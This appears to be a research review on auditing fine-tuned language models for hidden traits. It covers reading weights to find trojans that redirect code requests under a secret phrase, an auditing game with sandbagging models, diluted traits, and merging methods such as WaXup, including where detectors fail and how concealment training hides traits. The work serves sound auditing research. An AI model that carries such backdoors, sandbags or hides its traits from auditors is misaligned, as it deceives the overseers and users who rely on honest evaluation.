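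An auditor could test whether truncation hides the weaker trait by merging two adapters in known proportions and giving a reader the top 16 components, then the next 16. If the weaker trait appeared only in the second reading, truncation would be the cause. If it appeared in neither, the more likely cause would be the reader's training or output format.

### A one-page summary of the weights

A weight reader doesn't have to be trained on model organisms. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a fixed script to turn a weight difference into one page of text. He gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, this page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

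Most of the suspect models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. Some also had a trojan that made their code send requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" if the prompt contained a secret phrase.

The page has two tables of 40 rows. The first lists the words that line up best with the strongest SVD directions of the weight changes. The second covers the last layer's MLP, a block that processes each position separately. For each word in some sample answers, the script computes how fine-tuning changed the block's output and lists the words that this change made more likely. In one trojaned model, a row showed that "test" now made "invalid" more likely, which happened in none of 22 clean models.

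| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Trojaned, LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The language model also flagged 7 of 320 clean models with all layers fine-tuned. It correctly described the change in all 40 trojaned models it caught. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the trojan, the language model flagged none of the 47, so its judgments depended on those rows.

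Detection failed completely on the adapters because they changed only the attention matrices, which left the last MLP unchanged and the second table empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters, and the language model flagged none of those. As Bulut notes, this result covers only one page and two kinds of adapter. It doesn't show that adapters are unreadable, and LoRAcles read them successfully.

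Truncation can discard most of a weight change. In three of the fully fine-tuned models Bulut studied, the 16 strongest directions held only 15–19% of the squared size of the change to an MLP output matrix in a typical layer. Bulut therefore added the second table, which uses the whole change to one block.

The language model detected 15 of 16 trojaned models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the fine-tuning data, but only 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. At 4%, the page often had only one or two rows about the trojan. A second, stronger trait could push such rows off the page, which has room for only 40, even if the language model would have interpreted them correctly.

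Every trojaned model had a single hidden rule, so the experiment did not test detection of combined traits. The language model could list up to three findings, so the format allows for several traits. It also distinguished the change a developer asked for from the one nobody mentioned. When the brief permitted the redirect, it flagged only 1 of the 47 models.

The method's success depends heavily on the kind of trait. The language model flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of an address. It did not do significantly better than a short script that looked for new words in addresses. If a model had both a redirect and a one-character change, the method would probably report the first correctly and omit the second, because the page suits only the first.

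The last column of the table comes from an alternative method that takes little compute. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the suspect made at least twice as likely. This revealed the trojan even without its secret phrase, because "invalid" had become slightly more likely everywhere. Auditors who can run the suspect model should therefore test it this way as well as read its weights, particularly if it comes as an adapter.

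## When traits are mixed in the training data

When a developer puts examples of several traits into one fine-tuning set, the examples of each trait make up only part of the data. A detector that works when all the examples show a trait may not work when only 25% or 6% do. For instance, the language model that read one-page weight summaries missed more trojans when a smaller share of the data was poisoned.

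Most of the evidence on mixed data doesn't show whether detectors trained on single traits can detect combinations, which is what an auditor needs to know. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter on mixtures before testing it on a model with several traits, and the studies of dilution add ordinary text instead of a second trait. The closest case to single-trait training is a deception probe from an auditing game.

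### Two ways to dilute a trait

Shenoy and colleagues diluted the trait in two of their eight categories of training model. One of these, "Rare Quirks", has 100 models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations. Between 6% and 15% of the replies show an odd habit, such as opening every statement with an invented time of day and weather, and the rest are ordinary.

"Obscured Malign" has 56 models, each with its own harmful trait, such as building unhealthy emotional ties with the user. Most also have one or two distractors, which are unrelated quirks.

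| Models | Harmful trait | Distractors | Ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 75% | none | 25% |
| 14 | 38% | 37% (one quirk) | 25% |
| 14 | 25% | 25% (one quirk) | 50% |
| 14 | 25% | 50% (two quirks) | 25% |

If the two quirks in the bottom row have equal shares of the training data, no distractor has a larger share than the harmful trait. In that case, these models can't show what happens when a conspicuous trait like flattery has a much larger share than a trait like sabotage.

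A trait's share of the training data also differs from its number of examples. Shenoy and colleagues capped the harmful examples at 2,000 per model, so a model at the cap gets 2,000 whether they make up 75% of about 2,700 examples or 25% of 8,000. A "rare" trait can even have more examples than one with a much larger share. Every Rare Quirks model has at least 600 examples of its quirk, while the smallest Obscured Malign dataset has only 517 examples in total.

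In Obscured Malign, each model's label names only the harmful trait and omits the distractors and all the shares. Preference training on these labels should therefore make correct reports of distractors rarer. If a model has two distractors, an answer that matches its label perfectly names only one of the three traits, so its per-trait recall is 1/3.

Shenoy and colleagues report results for Obscured Malign as a whole but not for the four groups, so we don't know whether a harmful trait was harder to find at 25% than at 75%. They also report that preference training helped more on this category than on most others. The adapter may have falsely reported fewer traits, or it may have learned to ignore the distractors, but we can't tell which from the overall score.

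Since the models are public, someone could calculate results by group. But each group has different harmful traits, and some may be easier to describe. Planting the same trait at all four mixtures would be more informative.

### Why a share of the data is not a share of the behaviour

Suppose a trait appears in a share s of the training replies, and nothing in the prompts predicts which ones. If the model gives the trait a probability p, its average loss on that choice is

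−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = s. A perfectly trained model with a 10% share would therefore show the quirk in 10% of its replies.

They agree only if the model generates text with exactly the probabilities it learned. Many applications use a lower temperature, a setting that makes likely outputs even likelier. If we treat the trait as a single choice at the start of a reply, temperature T changes its probability to

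p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5, a trait with a learned probability of 10% appears in 1.2% of replies, and one with a learned probability of 75% appears in 90%. As the temperature approaches zero, the first trait disappears and the second appears in every reply.

Triggers separate the two shares further. Twenty of the Obscured Malign traits depend on the task, such as adding mistakes when a user asks for spelling corrections. The ordinary examples for these models include other triggers without the harmful behaviour, so the model also learns when not to behave harmfully. A model that learned this perfectly would add mistakes every time a user asked for spelling corrections and at no other time, whether the trait's share was 75% or 25%.

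Training on mixed data may not teach a model to show its traits together. Shenoy and colleagues generated the examples of each trait separately, so a model may learn to alternate between traits. If a harmful trait, two distractor traits and ordinary replies each make up 25% of the data, a typical reply might show one trait at full strength or none.

An auditor who averages a probe's scores over many replies can miss a trait that appears in only some of them. Suppose each of the three traits appears in a quarter of replies, scoring 1 on those and 0 on the rest. Each trait then averages 0.25, which is below a threshold of 0.5. If the auditor scores each reply separately, ten replies have a 94% chance of including at least one that reveals the harmful trait. In a model made by averaging weights, the traits could be diluted in every reply, so scoring replies separately might not help.

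Real models don't exactly reproduce the proportions of traits in their training data. Shenoy and colleagues found that their training models showed their traits at very different rates, and some never showed them during evaluation. Such models were more common in Rare Quirks, especially with the smaller language model, Qwen3-14B. Removing the Rare Quirks models with a rate of zero from an adapter's training set made no clear difference, so the researchers kept those models.

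A model can have a trait even if its measured rate is zero. If it shows the trait in 6% of replies, there is a 16% chance that none of 30 replies will show it. But if training failed to plant the trait, the adapter learns from the label to report a trait the model doesn't have. An expression check with more prompts would help to tell a rare trait from a missing one.

### Oak and Cedar

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an auditing game that also used distractors. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and another team had to work out which were sandbagging. One of the models, Cedar, underperforms on many kinds of test. Another, Oak, underperforms only on cybersecurity exercises where it can use tools, and it also has two harmless stylistic habits. Baobab, a harmless model, has the same two habits.

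The auditors worked in two phases, first without fine-tuning the models and then with fine-tuning. The last two columns give the probability they assigned to sandbagging at the end of each phase.

| Model | Sandbags | Distractors | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | on many tests | none | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | on one kind of test | two habits | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | the same two habits | 92% | 92% |
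| Maple | no | a different habit | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | none | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would average 2.5 correct. The auditors' probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules required a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model.

Their verdict on Oak was correct overall but also partly wrong. They correctly thought it was probably sandbagging on the cybersecurity exercises, giving this a 75% probability, but they gave a 92% probability that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where it wasn't. Scoring one verdict per model hides this error, much as any-match scoring hides missed traits.

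Shenoy and colleagues summarise the game by saying that ten detection methods all failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. That is fair about reliability, but the auditors tried several of the ten only after the game, and one method worked better than the summary suggests. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer raised Cedar's scores enough for the auditors to identify it as a sandbagger. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity exercises, where Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised the score by about 35 percentage points. It also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, which kept the auditors suspicious of a harmless model.

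The deception probes are the best evidence on single-trait training. The auditors trained them only on deception, by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes' scores were clearly raised on Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on that result. On Baobab and Oak, the harmless habits set off the probes. Later analysis found that Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when a password had restored its full performance.

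Baobab's result is a false report caused by an unrelated trait. Oak's could be a miss caused by the same trait, but a deception probe might have missed the sandbagging even without the distractors, because a model can fail a cybersecurity exercise without saying anything false. A version of Oak without the two habits would have been a useful control.

Shenoy and colleagues later applied their introspection adapter to Oak and Cedar, and 33.0% of the resulting answers reported sandbagging, about twice the rate for other misaligned models. The answers for Oak also often mentioned the distractors, either alongside sandbagging or instead of it, particularly when the question was about quirks in general rather than problematic behaviour.

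The adapter didn't report these distractors for Cedar, which suggests that it was reading them from Oak rather than inventing them. This is encouraging because the adapter's training set included Obscured Malign, whose labels should have discouraged it from reporting distractors. The result also suggests that an auditor should ask both kinds of question, since the wording seems to influence which trait the adapter reports.

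The 33.0% rate combines Oak and Cedar, so we can't tell from it whether Oak's distractors made reports of sandbagging less frequent. It is also modest evidence that a particular model sandbags, since a single report would raise an auditor's estimate of that probability only from 10% to about 19%. The rate over many answers could be more informative, but Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models built on the same base for comparison.

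### Diluting a trait with unrelated text

Ordinary examples can hide a trait even when there are no distractors. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on a single subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words and added them to the model's activations as it generated text.

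The baking model's differences produced words like "culinary", and adding these differences made the model write about cakes when asked for something else. A language model agent with this information and five chances to question the models identified at least the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 chances.

Minder and colleagues then mixed web text into the training data of three small language models. They kept the 40,000 documents containing the false facts and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding just 4,000, which lowered the trait's share of the data from 100% to 91%, weakened the traces considerably. At a share of 50%, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training.

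The traces therefore faded much faster than the trait's share of the training data fell. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to whatever all the training examples have in common. If every document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking, whatever the text. Once some documents are about other things, that bias causes errors.

To test this, they removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations. All three models became worse at predicting the baking documents and other training texts. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the difference was a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but replacing other directions in its activations had a similar effect.

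A detector trained on single-trait models could easily learn to rely on this constant tendency. It would then do worse on a model trained on mixed data even if the traits didn't interfere with each other. Shenoy and colleagues took precautions against such cues, including mixing ordinary conversations into the data for several categories of training model.

Some of the traces may have faded because the models learned the trait less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 documents reduced the traces to the level of the original model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The same happened to a lesser degree in the other two models. An auditor doesn't need to detect a trait that dilution has prevented the model from learning.

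A large earlier change to the model hid the traces much less. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything the models had learned about being assistants as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as before. Traces of narrow training that comes last may therefore remain easy to read despite a broad earlier change, but this comparison didn't test two narrow traits in one dataset. The models trained on pairs of subjects, such as mathematics and medicine, are some reason for hope because their activation shifts resembled the sum of the two separate shifts.

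### The same trait from a different recipe

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated dilution from trait strength. They trained three harmless quirks into small language models: the false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training recipes, three of which mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data.

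For each quirk, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until models trained with different recipes showed the quirk at similar rates in an expression check. Most models were within six percentage points of the reference model for their quirk. So a trait's share of the data can fall from 100% to 50% with little change in behaviour.

When traits were mixed in the training data, dilution no longer had a consistent effect on detection. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons between diluted and undiluted models, dilution substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

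This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they didn't hold the trait's strength constant. Keeping a diluted quirk at full strength may also take more intensive training, which could leave clearer traces. The studies used different detectors and mostly different models, so it isn't certain which difference matters.

Other parts of the training recipe had larger effects. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it, but 10.8% of the time when Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into the data for one of a model's original training stages. This result is discouraging for auditors because commercial models probably acquire many of their unplanned traits in a similar way, alongside everything else they learn.

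Models that learned a quirk from another model's replies were also hard to read, with an average of 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training examples have an unnatural style, which makes the quirk easier to find. A model that learns from another model's ordinary-sounding replies wouldn't pick up that style. Using a new source of examples for the submarine quirk changed the results, and so did using a different base model. Shuffling the examples mostly made little difference.

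These models had only about a billion parameters, and each had one harmless quirk. But the results affect how to interpret any test on combinations. If a detector succeeds on 41% of single-trait models and 16% of mixed ones, the second trait may not have caused the drop, because changing the training recipe alone produced a gap of that size. The same caution applies to *AuditBench*, where detectors did much better on models trained on documents than on conversations. Szablewski and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't equalise how strongly its models express their traits.

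A fair test needs controls trained with the same recipe. Suppose a model's training data are 25% flattery, 25% sabotage and 50% ordinary replies. The control would replace the sabotage examples with ordinary replies, making the data 25% flattery and 75% ordinary. If a detector finds flattery in the control but not in the mixed model, the sabotage examples probably caused the miss. If it misses flattery in both, the cause is more likely to be dilution or the training recipe.

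The two models might still flatter users at different rates. Correcting this would mean changing the learning rate or the amount of data, so the models would no longer be trained the same way. The safest approach would be to train two controls, one matched on its data and the other on its behaviour.

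## Training on models averaged in known shares

A developer who mixes training data for several traits can choose how many examples of each to include, but not how strongly the model will show each trait. Averaging two fine-tuned models at least lets the developer set each model's exact share of the weights. It also takes very little compute, so a self-reporting adapter can train on thousands of combinations. WaXup, which Boëlle and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026, uses this approach. Its merged training models are good examples of combinations only if averaging preserves both traits.

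### Why averaging can work

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that averaging two neural networks often produces a network with a far higher loss than either one. The exceptions are networks that share the early part of their training and networks whose neurons have first been reordered to match. Two models fine-tuned from the same base meet the first condition.

Such models often have linear mode connectivity, which means that performance stays high along the straight line between their weights. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) tests for this by evaluating averaged models at points along the line and looking for a significant drop. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) applies the test to two fine-tuned versions of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. The two versions were trained on the same data with different random seeds. The lowest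 accuracy on the line was only 0.7 percentage points below the average of the two ends.

An average of two models with different traits needs a different standard, since it isn't expected to match both. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes that when two models are trained on different rewards, the averaged model should score at least the average of their scores, weighted by their shares, on every reward. For example, if one model scores 1.0 for flattery and the other scores 0.2, an average with a 70% share of the first should score at least 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

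*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) also provides some support for the additive model of activations. It argues that adding two weight differences to a base model produces features that are approximately the sum of the features from adding each one separately.

Task arithmetic, which means adding and subtracting weight differences, can change behaviour as well as skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the proportion of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the proportion to 0.8%. Subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect.

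Traits can also respond smoothly to the amount added. In *Personality Vector*, the correlation between the multiplier on a weight difference and the model's score on a personality test was above 0.9 when the researchers added one trait, but averaged 0.58 when they added five at once. They attribute the drop to overlap between the weight differences. Consistent with this, randomly dropping half of each weight difference and scaling up the rest raised the correlation to 0.65. But they varied the multiplier up to 2.0 for single traits and only up to 0.4 for five, because larger totals damaged the model, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference.

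### How much of a trait survives

The clearest measurements come from Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on bad medical or financial advice. They averaged each of these misaligned models with either a harmless model or another misaligned one. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. Where both models were misaligned, 100% means the weighted average of their separate rates.

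| Share of the first misaligned model | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 80% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 70% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |

When a model with a trait is averaged with a harmless one, the trait fades much faster than the model's share falls, and at equal shares it is almost gone. The bad advice that the models were trained on persisted slightly longer as the share fell. At a 60% share, the medical Qwen model kept 37% of its bad advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. At equal shares, none of the five merging methods that Zhou and Rodolà compared preserved either behaviour.

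Much of this loss may be dilution, since it occurs even when the partner has no conflicting trait. At a 75% share, the medical Qwen model kept 38% of its broad misalignment when the partner was a random weight change, compared with 51% with the harmless partner.

A model's share of the average is also a poor measure of its influence. Zhou and Rodolà scaled each partner's weight difference to the same size as the misaligned model's. When they skipped this step, one strongly aligned partner removed both behaviours with a share of only 10%. If one weight difference has length 1 and another has length 4, they contribute lengths of 0.7 and 1.2 to a 70/30 average, so the model with the smaller share makes the larger change. *M2A* (2026) reports that the merging coefficient doesn't reliably control how a merged model behaves.

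Equal shares don't preserve traits equally either. Khan and colleagues averaged their general model separately with each of four specialists. In equal shares, the average kept 83%, 77% and 75% of three specialists' gains, but only 33% of the fourth's gain in resisting misleading instructions hidden in the text. Averaging all four specialists kept 52% of their gains, while adding all four weight changes at full strength kept 42% and lowered general accuracy by nine points. The pairs of image tasks that kept 98.9% of their accuracy had an advantage because Ilharco and colleagues added the weight differences and used validation data to choose how strongly to apply them.

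### Which merges fail

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged language-task adapters in 25 random groups of eight. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group kept every task's loss within 10%. The losses depended strongly on the task and hardly at all on the merging method. In one group, one task lost 71–79% under all three methods. Replacing it with more compatible tasks cut the group's worst loss to below 20%.

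Comparing the fine-tuned models' activations on the same inputs partly predicted the failures. Tasks whose models had unusually distant activations did worst. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including how often two models change a weight in opposite directions, did not correlate significantly with the losses, although that comparison covered only 28 pairs.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (*Will it Merge?*, 2026) give a different explanation. They trained hundreds of adapters that each corrected one factual error, then merged them in random sets. The best predictor of whether a correction survived was how close the base model had already been to the right answer. The most robust corrections survived about equally well whichever others they were merged with. If this carries over to traits, flattery should survive merging fairly well, since many base models already flatter a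 little, and sabotage controlled by a password should be more fragile. In the experiment that added pairs of trait directions to a model's activations, both traits likewise faded only in pairs where the model shows neither by default.

Sometimes the whole model fails. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, combined a mathematics model and a coding model that solved 84.4% and 81.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. The merged model solved 22.0%, even though it contained no more than a quarter of either weight difference. Lee and colleagues measure interference at each weight as

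interference = average of the squared changes − square of the average change

If one model raises a weight by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.1, the average change is 0.1 and the interference is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. This is the variance of the two changes. Their warning score for K models is

score = c × √(average interference / K)

where c is the strength at which the average is applied to the base model. Across 22 merges, a threshold on this score caught five of the seven that fell far below the base model and gave no false alarms. They then used it to predict 14 further merges and got 12 right.

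Differences between the studies may explain the apparent conflict between this result and Cao and colleagues' finding that weight measures were uninformative. Lee and colleagues' score depends on the absolute size of the changes, and it predicts whether the merged model breaks down, not which task it loses. Lee and colleagues' specialist models had also changed far more than a typical LoRA adapter changes a model. In both studies, counting opposite signs was a poor guide.

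Averaging also can't reproduce traits that arise only when a model learns two things together. Zhou and Rodolà found an example in activation oracles. An oracle trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word from another model 23.7% of the time. Oracles trained on either task alone succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and no average of the two exceeded 12.6%. The best weighted sum of the two separate weight differences accounted for 37% of the squared size of the joint one. An adapter that trains on averages would therefore get no examples of such traits.

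A trait that no longer shows in a merged model's behavior may still be detectable in its activations. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) reports that merged models perform between their parents, but that their activations can encode more information than either parent's. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing each capability alone may miss interference between them, which is a reason to include prompts that call for both traits at once, such as one in which a user proudly shares broken code.

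### How WaXup works

WaXup applies the idea of mixup to models instead of pictures or recordings. It starts from a collection of experts, which are models fine-tuned from the same base, each with a description of what it learned. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw an expert at random. With a fixed probability, also draw a second expert and a share λ.
2. If there are two experts, average their weights, giving λ to the first and 1 − λ to the second.
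3. Attach the self-reporting adapter and ask the model what it was fine-tuned to do.
4. Compare the answer with the description or descriptions, and update only the adapter.

Boëlle and colleagues treat experts drawn alone exactly as Diff Interpretation Tuning does. To merge LoRA experts, they average the products BA. Averaging B and A separately would give a different result, because it would multiply one expert's B by the other's A.

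Suppose the first expert flatters users, the second sabotages code, and λ = 0.7. Averaging their weights is simple, but deciding what the adapter should output for the merged model is harder. Boëlle and colleagues use two targets.

The first is a weighted loss over both descriptions:

loss = λ × loss(first description) + (1 − λ) × loss(second description)

To keep the arithmetic short, let the descriptions be the single tokens "flattery" and "sabotage". If the adapter gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is

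0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.97

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. An adapter that learned these probabilities perfectly would answer "flattery" 70% of the time and "sabotage" 30% of the time, but it would not learn to name both traits in one answer.

An auditor could use this to estimate λ by sampling 100 answers and counting how often each description appears, with a standard error of about five percentage points. But if the adapter always output its most likely answer, as it did in Boëlle and colleagues' tests with this loss, every answer would be "flattery". Longer descriptions would also appear less often than they should, because the method divides each loss by the description's length. If the flattery description had 20 tokens and the sabotage description 10, the ideal frequencies would be 54% and 46% instead of 70% and 30%.

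The second target is a single description that another language model writes by combining the original two, such as "I flatter users and deliberately fail coding tasks unless the prompt contains a password". The adapter trains on this description with the ordinary loss. In one real case, Boëlle and colleagues combined a model that writes in metaphors of frozen lakes and statues with one that mentions people whose surnames begin with M.

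A combined description teaches the adapter to name both traits but omits their shares. The instructions for writing it require equal emphasis and no ranking, so a 70/30 merge would get the same sentence as an equal one. Boëlle and colleagues used this target only for equal merges, where the combined behaviour is easiest to define. Since the training program has the value of λ, it could easily add the shares to the sentence, and an adapter trained that way could be scored on both tasks.

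### Results on language tasks

Boëlle and colleagues first repeated the hidden-topic experiment of Goel and colleagues with a smaller language model, Gemma 3 1B. The adapter already scored 4.73 out of 5 without merging, and WaXup raised the score only to 4.76.

They then fine-tuned experts on 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi or finding the largest number in each of several lists. Half of the adapter's training batches contained merged experts and used the weighted loss. For the test, they took 90 of the tasks, split each task's data in two, and trained one expert on each half. The adapter trained on the first expert and had to describe the second. The test experts were therefore new to the adapter, but it had already seen their tasks and descriptions in training.

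The table gives the average score out of 5 for Gemma 3 1B over ten training runs. The training experts had rank 16, and the columns show the rank of the test experts.

| Change to the training experts | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Random noise | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.66 |
| Random scaling | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| Merging (WaXup) | 4.82 | 4.87 | 4.89 |

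Random scaling is the most informative control. It multiplies one expert's weight difference by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3 and leaves the description unchanged, so it involves no combinations. At rank 16, it raised the score from 4.64 to 4.80, about 70% of WaXup's gain. The remaining difference is uncertain because the 95% interval for random scaling (4.72 to 4.88) includes WaXup's score. At rank 1, though, it achieved only about a quarter of WaXup's gain.

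Scaling may do so well partly because many of WaXup's merges were nearly single experts. The researchers drew λ from a beta distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. With the setting used in the table, about two thirds of the merges gave one expert more than 90% of the weight. In these merges, the adapter receives a slightly weakened expert with a small disturbance, and the weighted loss trains it mostly to produce that expert's description. This could make the adapter less sensitive to irrelevant differences between experts without teaching it much about combinations.

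### Results on *AuditBench*

For the harder test, Boëlle and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' training models. They merged pairs of these models in equal shares, used combined descriptions, and varied the proportion of merged models in training from 25% to 75%. They had found the weighted loss less effective on this test, perhaps because the descriptions are full sentences about complex behaviour.

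With 75% merged models, the share of answers that pointed to the planted trait peaked 4.7 percentage points higher than without merging, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. The gain was largest, at 7.3 points, for models that had learned their trait from sample conversations and then been penalised for confessing. It was only 0.4 points for models that had learned their trait from documents and then also been penalised for confessing.

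Without merging, the adapter quickly memorised its training models. After 300 steps it had seen each one about 18 times and its training loss was below 0.01. Its score on *AuditBench* then began to fall. With merging, it kept improving for much longer. Random scaling prevented the later decline but didn't raise the peak, so varying the experts' strength can't fully explain the benefit of merging here.

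Merging gave the adapter both new models and 16,778 newly written descriptions, whereas random scaling reused the original 520. The more varied wording might have helped by itself. A control could test this by keeping the experts separate and having a language model rephrase their descriptions.

The adapter might also have started to name two traits per answer. Answers were graded only on whether they would help an auditor discover the planted trait, so an answer with one right trait and one invented trait could count as a success. If a second guess were as likely to be right as the first, adding a second guess to just over a third of the answers would produce the whole gain. Counting the traits in each answer would show whether this happened.

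The training makes this less likely, because whenever the model was merged, the question included a hint that it had a mixture of two behaviours. The adapter could therefore learn to name two traits with the hint and one without it. Boëlle and colleagues left the hint out of the *AuditBench* test, which was fair to the adapter trained without merging. But an adapter trained with the hint might name only one trait when an auditor questions a real combination without it. If the auditor always includes the hint to be safe, the adapter might name a second trait that the model doesn't have.

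### Trained on blends, tested on single traits

None of these experiments tested merged models, so the results don't show whether an adapter, with or without WaXup, can identify both traits of a merged model or estimate λ. On *AuditBench*, every merge was equal, so λ never varied in training.

Boëlle and colleagues also don't report checking whether the merged training models still express their traits. If equal averaging weakened those traits as much as it weakened misalignment in the models averaged with harmless partners, many combined descriptions would name behaviour that the merged model no longer shows. The adapter might still learn from traces of the traits in the activations, but it might also learn to report traits on very weak evidence, which would increase false reports. Broad misalignment wasn't trained directly, so the traits in the training models might survive averaging better,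 although the bad medical advice was trained directly and didn't survive an equal average either.

Because the categories use slightly different questions, the researchers also never merged models from different categories, such as one that has a trigger and one that plays a harmful role. A commercial model may have traits from different categories.

The missing test would take little work, since *AuditBench* is public. Someone could merge the models for each pair of traits at shares of 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10, check which traits the merged models still show, and question them using adapters trained with and without merging. The results should include per-trait recall and false reports, with and without the hint. To separate dilution from interference, the same adapters should also be used to question single-trait models scaled down to 50% or 70% of their strength. If an adapter detects flattery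 at 70% strength but misses it in a 70/30 merge with sabotage, dilution can't explain the miss.

Concealment could make these merged models harder to audit than either parent. Every *AuditBench* model was trained not to confess its trait. An equal average would halve each planted trait but keep the concealment at nearly full strength, to the extent that it is the same in both parents. Averaging preserved the misalignment that two models shared in the same way. The scaled-down models would be an imperfect control, because their concealment would be weaker along with their trait. A better control would merge each *AuditBench* model with a model trained only to deny having unusual traits.
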